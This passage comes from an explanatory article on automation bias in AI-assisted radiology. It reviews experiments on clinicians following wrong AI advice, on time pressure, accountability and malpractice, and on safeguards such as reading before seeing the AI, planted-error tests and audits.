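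Eye tracking suggests that the readers kept looking at the cancers the AI had missed. They fixated on them 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, and the fixations were slightly shorter with AI. These changes are small compared with a 32-point drop in sensitivity. The readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, long viewing times in a log would not prove that the radiologist had judged the images independently.

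False positive marks from AI can mislead radiologists too, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, half of which had a false AI mark. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings that the spots AI had falsely marked were not aneurysms. With AI, this fell to 23%, and they recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRIs. For the three very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI.

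The experiment didn't test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, but many readers assumed that the AI's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. This attitude would produce a high *d*. Some also said that having the AI's results encourages complacency. But the AI did help the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

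The way software presents its advice can make people accept it sooner. In a chest X-ray experiment that RSNA describes, some AI advice came with a "local" explanation, which points to the relevant part of the image. Physicians who saw these explanations were right 92.8% of the time when the advice was correct, but only 23.6% of the time when it was wrong. They also spent less time considering the advice and tended to trust it sooner, whether or not it was correct.

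In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI cut the average reading time per examination from 21 seconds to 13, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. The researchers didn't set the pace, so the readers may have missed more cancers because they read faster, or read faster because the AI had already reassured them.

These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average can still make some serious errors by following it. Following wrong advice can be rational, since someone with a very accurate adviser should sometimes change their mind and will occasionally be wrong as a result. The experiments also differed in how they presented the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw a probability for each abnormality, while Dratsch and colleagues' participants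 saw a specific category, after first receiving 10 correct suggestions in a row. It's easier to accept a category than to decide what to do with a 40% probability.

### Adding a countdown

None of these experiments put the readers under time pressure. The readers in Acosta and colleagues' study corrected many of the errors in their AI drafts, but they had no worklist waiting. A direct test would vary both the time limit and the quality of the AI's advice. There seems to be no such experiment in radiology, though one may exist.

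The nearest equivalent comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The participants did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

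| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments that changed to the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Participants relied on the AI significantly more under the countdown, but the rate at which they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI answer stayed at about 7%. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumor cells, a threshold for one type of genetic test. When participants switched to the wrong side, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

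With only 19 cases in each group, the experiment can't rule out a sizable change from the countdown. The true rate could be about 4 percentage points higher or lower with the countdown than without it, even if we treat every estimate as independent. The 7% is also not an estimate of *d*, because the 280 estimates include many where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. The rate must be higher among the cases where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong.

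Some of the rise in reliance could be noise. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by comparing how far each estimate moved between the two rounds with how far it ended up from the AI's. Hurried estimates are likely to be less consistent, so they would move more between rounds even if participants ignored the AI. Their statistical model, in which the AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48, doesn't fully correct for this, because a less consistent first estimate is also a worse predictor of the second.

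If the increase is real, it didn't harm accuracy overall. Participants who used AI under time pressure had a smaller average error than participants who worked without AI and could take their time. Relying on the AI when time is short can be sensible if it is usually right, but the risk is mostly in the cases where it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same group, adds that time pressure made how far pathologists followed the AI's estimate depend less on how close it was to their own. Hurried pathologists thus seemed less selective about which advice to accept.

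Rosbach and colleagues cite two experiments outside medicine with conflicting results. Under time pressure, people relied more on automation in one and less in the other. One likely reason is that consulting an AI can take time as well as save it. A radiologist who has to open a second image to see the AI's marks may skip that step when busy, which would lower *d*. But a "normal" tag in the worklist or a draft that is ready to sign lets the radiologist finish sooner by accepting the AI's answer, so being in a hurry would make acceptance more likely.

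There is direct evidence that wrong AI advice misleads radiologists, but the evidence that hurrying makes this worse comes from one small pathology experiment with mixed results. It is a plausible inference from the two that a radiologist with a long worklist misses more of the AI's errors. A countdown is a poor imitation of a long worklist, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. It forces everyone to finish each image within the same few seconds, whereas a busy radiologist decides which scans to hurry through and may choose the ones the AI has called normal.

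### Reading first and seeing the AI second

One way to reduce deference is to hide the AI's answer until the radiologist has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first, which they could change after seeing the AI's results.

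Radiologists who saw the AI from the start accepted 71% of its positive flags, compared with 65% in the other group. On findings where experts usually agree, their accuracy was 96% when the AI was right, compared with 94% in the other group, and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 66%. Overall miss rates were almost the same, at 16% and 17%. The groups were small, and only some of these differences met the researchers' fairly lenient threshold for significance.

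Recording a provisional diagnosis took no measurable extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individual times varied so much that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

Once the radiologists had committed to a diagnosis, they rarely changed it, revising only 70 of 10,560, which was 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI. In 18 cases, they withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. They had made roughly 770 such findings, calculated from the published percentages, so they withdrew only about 2% of them. This is close to a *d* of zero, but the drawback is that they also ignored most of the AI's flags for findings they had not reported themselves.

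Radiologists may be more willing to reconsider when the AI alerts them only to highly suspicious mammograms. In the German breast screening project that Eisemann and colleagues studied, a safety-net alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged such a mammogram to be normal, and radiologists accepted more than a quarter of these alerts. The same software showed its "normal" tags in the worklist, before the radiologist had opened the images. Radiologists therefore first judged the highly suspicious mammograms without seeing the AI's result, but they could see it before reading the mammograms tagged normal, where the AI might have missed a cancer.

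A department could hide the "normal" tags until after the first reading, but it would probably lose some of the time the tags save. In Yongin, clean results like these accounted for nearly all of the time saved. The first reading also protects patients only if the radiologist examines the image carefully, and a radiologist who is an hour behind can record "normal" after a glance and wait to see whether the AI flags anything.

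## Does being answerable keep the review real?

Hospitals that use AI usually still require a radiologist to sign the report, and supporters expect this to protect patients from the AI's errors. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, calls supervision by a radiologist essential for both legal reasons and patient safety. Supporters reason that radiologists answer for mistakes in the reports they sign, so they have a motive to check the AI's work and will therefore check it.

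Holding radiologists accountable can fail to produce a real review. The penalty for a mistake may be too rare or too distant to affect how someone reads a particular scan, and it may encourage agreeing with the AI instead of being right. Even a radiologist who wants to check the AI's output needs enough time, a clear view of the evidence, and an employer who doesn't penalize them for slowing down.

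### A real but distant penalty

Radiologists do answer for their errors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* covers a 30-year analysis in which 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

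The strength of this motive for checking a single scan depends on how likely a skipped search is to lead to a payment. Suppose the AI calls 1,000 chest X-rays normal and is wrong about 5 of them, and a radiologist who searched them all would find 4 of the 5. Skipping those searches then adds 4 misses. If one miss in 50 leads to a payment of about $350,000, there is one payment for every 12,500 skipped searches, or about $28 per search. That is more than the $10.50 a radiologist earns for a chest X-ray at $50 per work RVU, so searching would make financial sense for someone who paid personally. If only one miss in 500 leads to a payment, the average falls below $3 per search, and opening the next X-ray pays better.

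These odds are invented, and radiologists don't know the real ones either. An insurer usually pays for a lawsuit, often years later, whereas the next study is waiting now. Most radiologists also care about their patients regardless of lawsuits. But a conscientious radiologist who is an hour behind still doesn't know which 5 of the 1,000 clean results are wrong.

### Experiments on accountability

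Psychologists have tested, mostly in simulated flights, whether accountability makes people check automated aids. In a task of this kind, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

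The aid failed to flag six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. If deference explains the difference, *d* was about 0.39. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of 6, even though the gauges showed they were wrong. Still, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability directly in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). What they had to answer for also mattered. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that responsibility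 for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Radiologists answer to a court for accuracy, but they may also answer to an employer for the number of studies they report, and the employer checks far more often.

Another experiment with students suggests that accountability helps. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding participants accountable eliminated the difference.

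The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same approach with airline pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. But the researchers found this pattern afterward, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

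Kupfer and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision didn't make them check the AI more, but warning them about its possible errors did. A radiologist might similarly benefit more from knowing what kinds of nodules the software misses than from another reminder that they are responsible for the report.

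A signature may work more like a reminder than like the interviews in the flight experiments, because radiologists sign dozens of reports a day and rarely have to explain one. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that earlier experiments were mostly short and had an authority figure in the room, so nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins told 20 of 40 participants that they would have to give an interview after a computer simulation, and their behavior changed even without an authority figure present. But Wilkins told the other 20 that nobody was collecting data, so the difference might come from feeling watched rather than from expecting an interview.

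Checking was also much easier in the flight simulations, where the gauges were on the same screen as the aid and a glance was enough to catch a mistake. To check a clean result on an abdominal CT, a radiologist has to search several hundred images. Accountability may therefore be enough to get a student to look at a gauge but not enough to get a hurried radiologist to spend another five minutes on a scan.

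### A motive to agree with the AI

Accountability can also make people conform. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarizes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people shift toward the opinion of whoever will judge them when they know that opinion, and think more carefully when they don't. A radiologist who sees an AI mark on a scan can easily guess that a lawyer would criticize them for ignoring it, and so may go along with the mark.

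Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a permanent record of the AI's results affects radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up. These results were wrong for 12 patients, marking 4 with cancer as normal and 8 without cancer as abnormal. In some sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another, that they would be deleted.

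| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without outlines, the radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the results would stay on file (P = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.13). The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left 40 decisions about the 8 healthy patients and 20 about the 4 with cancer. The belief that results would be kept changed only about two decisions in the first group and one in the second.

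These five radiologists followed wrong advice slightly more often when there was a permanent record, which should have made them more answerable. This is weak evidence against the argument that answerability keeps the review real. The effect could be larger in a hospital, because Bernstein and colleagues couldn't reproduce the threat of a real lawsuit. Outlining the suspicious area seemed to help, but that session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

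Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists have reason to worry about liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it.

Bernstein's group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan twice, first without AI and then with it.

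*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the earlier version of the paper, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give 41%.

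In earlier work, the group also found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed with it. A radiologist who mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore accept the AI's doubtful marks, recommend another scan, and move quickly through the clean results. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

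The participants read a short scenario online, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, so a real trial could end differently. They also judged only cases where the AI had been right. No one yet knows whether a first reading without AI would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

### Slowing down for doubtful cases

Supporters of sign-off can reply that good radiologists read plain cases quickly and slow down when something looks doubtful, even if they have a target to meet. There is evidence for this. Radiologists in Yongin spent longer on X-rays with high abnormality scores even when they couldn't see the scores, and mammogram readers in England sped up by a quarter during a session without finding significantly fewer cancers.

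But spending extra time on doubtful studies leaves less for the others. Suppose a department expects 30 studies an hour and 3 of them are doubtful. If the radiologist spends 6 minutes on each doubtful study, the other 27 get about 93 seconds each. If the target doubles to 60 and the radiologist still spends 6 minutes on each of the 6 doubtful studies, the other 54 get about 27 seconds each, a drop of more than two-thirds.

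The AI also affects which cases look doubtful. Radiologists in Yongin spent less time on clean X-rays when they could see the AI's result, so slowing down for doubtful cases may do little to protect a patient whose nodule the AI has missed.

### Signing for someone else's reading

Radiologists signed reports based on other people's work long before AI, and in teaching hospitals they still do so every day. Medicare requires more than a signature. The federal regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, allows payment only if a physician other than a resident performs or reviews the interpretation. CMS's manual also requires the physician to confirm the review in writing.

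A malpractice claim requires an injured patient, but the payment rule applies to every study. A teaching physician who countersigns a resident's correct report without looking at the images has still broken the rule.

The weak point is proving that the review took place. An older version of the regulation required documentation that the physician had personally performed the interpretation or reviewed it with the resident. FindLaw's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* now lists that paragraph as "reserved", meaning it is empty. The manual's statement is still the physician's own account, and a template can insert it in a second. Thomas Greeson, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described a small settlement between the Justice Department and an academic medical center as a reminder to document these reviews properly. Better documentation makes it easier to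 prosecute someone who lies about a review, but it doesn't make the review more thorough.

In an extreme case of nominal review, a jury convicted Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist in Georgia, of fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011). His company read scans remotely for hospitals that had no full-time radiologist. He had signed tens of thousands of reports for over a dozen hospitals when neither he nor any other radiologist had looked at the images. Assistants who weren't physicians had read the scans and prepared the reports.

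Computer records were central to the case. AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm exec headed to jail* reports that Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Even if each viewing was of a different study, he viewed images for only about 8% of the reports. Some reports went out under his name while he was on planes without internet access, according to HealthExec's *Teleradiologist found guilty of fraud*. A judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

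Reddy was fully answerable for his reports, and that didn't stop him. Because he was a criminal, his case is weak evidence of how honest radiologists behave when busy. It is more useful for showing which records can reveal that a review never happened. He signed about 290 reports a day, including weekends, compared with an average of about 49 in the analysis of 46 million US studies. That number was suspicious but not impossible, since 290 chest X-rays would take only 73 minutes at Yongin's pace of 15 seconds each. The image records were much stronger evidence that he had skipped reviews.

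Those records need protection too. Get Nick Law's *Jail Time for Radiologist's Health Care Fraud* says that when the government subpoenaed the records, Reddy told employees to destroy the originals and create false ones.

### What records can show

A radiologist who signs an AI draft after a two-second glance would pass the test Reddy failed, because the log would show that they opened the images. Other records can reveal more about how they reviewed them.

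| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the signer opened the images | A report signed without looking | A quick glance |
| Which images appeared on screen, and for how long | Part of a CT that the radiologist never displayed | Scrolling without paying attention |
| An opinion saved before the AI's result appeared | What the radiologist thought without the AI | A careless first opinion |
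| Changes to the AI's draft | Corrections and added findings | Edits to the wording alone |
| Results on cases where the AI is known to be wrong | How often the radiologist catches its errors | A poor review of some other scan |

The last record is the most useful because it measures what the review is meant to achieve. The others mostly help identify clearly inadequate reviews.

Hospitals already have the timestamps to enforce a minimum reading time, but a minimum would flag some adequate readings and miss some inadequate ones. In experiments, radiologists noticed obvious cancers on chest X-rays in a quarter of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones even with unlimited time. A minimum of 8 seconds would flag up to a quarter of the X-rays that AI had marked normal in Singapore, and some of those readings were probably fine. A radiologist could also avoid being flagged by leaving the image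 open while doing something else.

A minimum time per image makes even less sense for CT. Software can cut the same scan into slices 5 millimeters or 1 millimeter thick, and the thinner slices can produce five times as many images of the same anatomy. Radiologists also skip many of the extra sets of images unless they need them for a particular problem.

Lawyers already use these timings. In a 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on a CT of the head and neck and missed bleeding around the patient's brain. The patient's lawyer used the keystroke records to argue that the radiologist had spent half a second per image, which led to a larger settlement. Cases like this give radiologists a motive to keep images open for longer, whether or not they look at them.

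### Limits on workload and speed

A limit on the number of studies would directly address the shortage of time. It would also protect radiologists who want to check the AI but would otherwise fall behind their colleagues. The right limit is still hard to choose because it depends on the radiologist and the type of study.

At the remote-reading company, shifts with a major error averaged 13 examinations an hour, and shifts without one averaged 11. These figures don't show that 11 is a safe speed, and they can't justify a limit of 11 or 12. If every shift were the same length and every examination carried the same risk at any speed, shifts with an error would average about 15.

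Limits on residents' hours show that when regulators guess at a number, the rule may not reliably make patients safer. New York limited residents to 80 hours a week in 1989. Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind the rule, later wrote that he had worked out the number informally on his porch. Shorter hours improved residents' sleep and quality of life, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit to patient safety.

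If the number of patients stays the same, a limit that slows reading also means longer shifts, more radiologists or a longer queue. Longer shifts could cancel the benefit, since errors were most common late in the day in some fatigue research. A limit on hours alone wouldn't stop an employer from raising the number of studies per hour once AI makes each one quicker to report.

A department can avoid a bad limit without knowing the perfect one, though. It could start from its current pace and raise targets only as far as the measured time its own radiologists have saved on documentation allows. This wouldn't prove that the current pace is safe, but it would keep the AI from becoming a reason to spend less time on the images.

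### A first opinion without the AI

Recording a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's result made the veterinary radiologists slightly less likely to defer to it, without measurably increasing their reading time. The mock jurors were also much more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, which gives radiologists a legal incentive to read first.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect that two readings would reduce automation bias but might take longer. The added time depends on how much the radiologist has to record. Choosing "normal" or "abnormal" might take 5 seconds per chest X-ray, or about 8 minutes a day for someone who reads 100. Dictating a full report first would use up most of the time an AI draft saves.

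Recording the provisional opinion also lets the department see whether radiologists often change a correct first opinion to match a wrong AI result. But jurors in the experiment gave radiologists credit for making a first reading, not for its quality, so a radiologist who carelessly wrote "normal" for every scan might satisfy them too.

### Planted errors and audits

A department could test whether radiologists are checking the AI's results by adding old studies to the worklist with AI results it knows are wrong, such as a CT with a confirmed tumor that the AI had called normal. The radiologists wouldn't know which studies were tests, so they couldn't win approval by agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. Tetlock's research suggests that people think most carefully under this kind of accountability.

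Planted errors could also improve checking. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had seen an automated system fail during training relied on it less afterward. This doesn't prove that planted errors would work in a busy radiology department, where the effect might wear off or radiologists might start to distrust an AI that is usually right.

A small test is enough to catch serious deference. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 90% of the planted lesions, an average of 18 in 20 cases. If the same radiologist defers to the AI half the time, the average falls to 9. A pass mark of 15 would misclassify either kind of radiologist only about 1% of the time. But someone who defers on one case in ten would find about 16 of the 20, and detecting that reliably would take around 80 cases.

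Twenty chest X-rays take only a few minutes to read, but 20 abdominal CTs take more than five hours at 16 minutes each. The department would also have to keep the fake results out of real patients' records and find old scans that radiologists don't recognize. It would need radiologists to read the same cases without AI, too, because a radiologist can misread a hard case without deferring to the AI.

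A department can audit quickly signed reports without using fake patients. A second radiologist rereads a sample of the scans without seeing the first report or the AI's result, and the department compares the miss rate with that of slower reports of the same type. Misses are rare, so the audit needs a large sample. If 1% of the slower reports contain a miss and 2% of the quick ones do, it needs about 2,300 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Rereading 4,600 chest X-rays at 15 seconds each would take about 19 hours, while rereading as many abdominal CTs would take more than 1,200 hours.

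Software could make audits less work. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a program that compares the finished report with an AI's reading of the images and alerts the radiologist only if they disagree. This works badly if the same AI wrote the draft, because the program will find no disagreement when the radiologist accepts the draft, even if the draft is wrong. A different AI could catch some of those errors, but only if it doesn't miss the same lesions.

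### Credit for checking, and fewer studies to check

If a target counts only finished studies, every minute of checking makes a radiologist look less productive. An employer could remove part of this penalty by giving credit for checking time. A radiologist who earns 12,940 work RVUs in 1,500 reading hours a year earns about 0.048 RVUs in 20 seconds. Adding that to the 0.21 RVUs for a chest X-ray would raise the credit by 23% and cost the employer about $2.40 per X-ray at $50 per RVU.

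A fixed credit would remove a reason not to check but wouldn't give radiologists a reason to check, because they would get the credit either way. Paying for logged time instead would reward them for leaving studies open. Combining a fixed credit with occasional planted errors seems more promising, because radiologists would have time to check and some chance of being caught if they didn't. There is little direct evidence on how radiologists would respond.

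Another way to make time is to stop asking radiologists to check everything. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms in which AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. This reduced second readings by up to 87% and total readings by up to about 44%, about the same saving as in the MASAI trial.

The design depends on the first reader working independently. If the radiologist sees the AI's "normal" result and defers to it, the two agree, and no second radiologist looks at the mammogram. The simulation used past mammograms, so it couldn't measure how often this would happen. A screening program would have to hide the AI's result until the first reader had finished.

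Agarwal and colleagues' calculations favor letting AI handle some studies alone. This would also free time, but whether the remaining patients benefit depends on how the employer uses that time. Suppose a radiologist has 200 minutes for 100 studies and spends 1 minute on each of the 30 easiest, which leaves about 2.4 minutes for each of the other 70. If AI takes over the 30 easy studies and the radiologist keeps all 200 minutes, the harder ones get almost 2.9 minutes each. If the employer instead keeps the old average of 2 minutes per study, the harder ones get only 2 minutes each, down from 2.4.
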